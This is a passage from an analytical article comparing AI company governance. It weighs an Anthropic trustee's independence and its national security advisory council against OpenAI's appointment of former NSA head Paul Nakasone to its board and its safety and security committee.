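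The size of a fee would matter more than whether there is one. As a rough comparison, Nasdaq's rules, which apply to directors and not to trustees, generally don't count a director as independent if the company has paid them more than $120,000 in a year for work outside the board. A few thousand dollars a meeting, as Axon paid, would be unlikely to sway the head of a large think tank. Anthropic already publishes the principle for paying trustees, so it could easily say whether Fontaine is paid for his work on the council.

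Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin, objects to Fontaine's place on the trust for a different reason. He argues that because only four trustees elect most of the board, the security establishment got a say in the company without having to buy it. On this view, a rule about fees or recusal wouldn't solve the problem, because Fontaine's outlook would be the same if he were unpaid. Davis is right that the trust is where a former official's outlook could have the most effect. But one of four trustees can't elect a director alone, and a trust that oversees a company with military customers needs someone who understands those customers.

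### A former official with a vote

OpenAI gave a former security official much more formal power. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board of directors. He also joined the board's safety and security committee. That September, OpenAI said the committee would get briefings on safety tests for major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

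Luber is the council member most like Nakasone, having held senior jobs at the same two organizations. Both could probably give a company similar warnings about foreign hackers. But as a director, Nakasone had a legal right to see the company's records and a vote on what it did next. As far as outsiders know, Luber has neither at Anthropic. If an executive dismissed the warning, Nakasone could try to persuade the committee to hold back the model, while Luber could repeat the warning or resign.

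Having a formal vote on the committee does not prove that Nakasone influenced its decisions. He was one of several members, and the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one. Outsiders know what powers the committee has but little about how it has used them, which is only somewhat more than they know about Anthropic's council.

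The appointment also worried people who distrust the security agencies. Edward Snowden, who leaked the National Security Agency's secrets in 2013, said it was a reason never to trust OpenAI. Anthropic would face the same objection if it let its council delay a release. This power might make some releases safer, but it would give a veto to a group with no AI safety specialist. Appointing a safety researcher to the trust, which already has a right to information and power over the board, would probably do more for safety and raise less suspicion.
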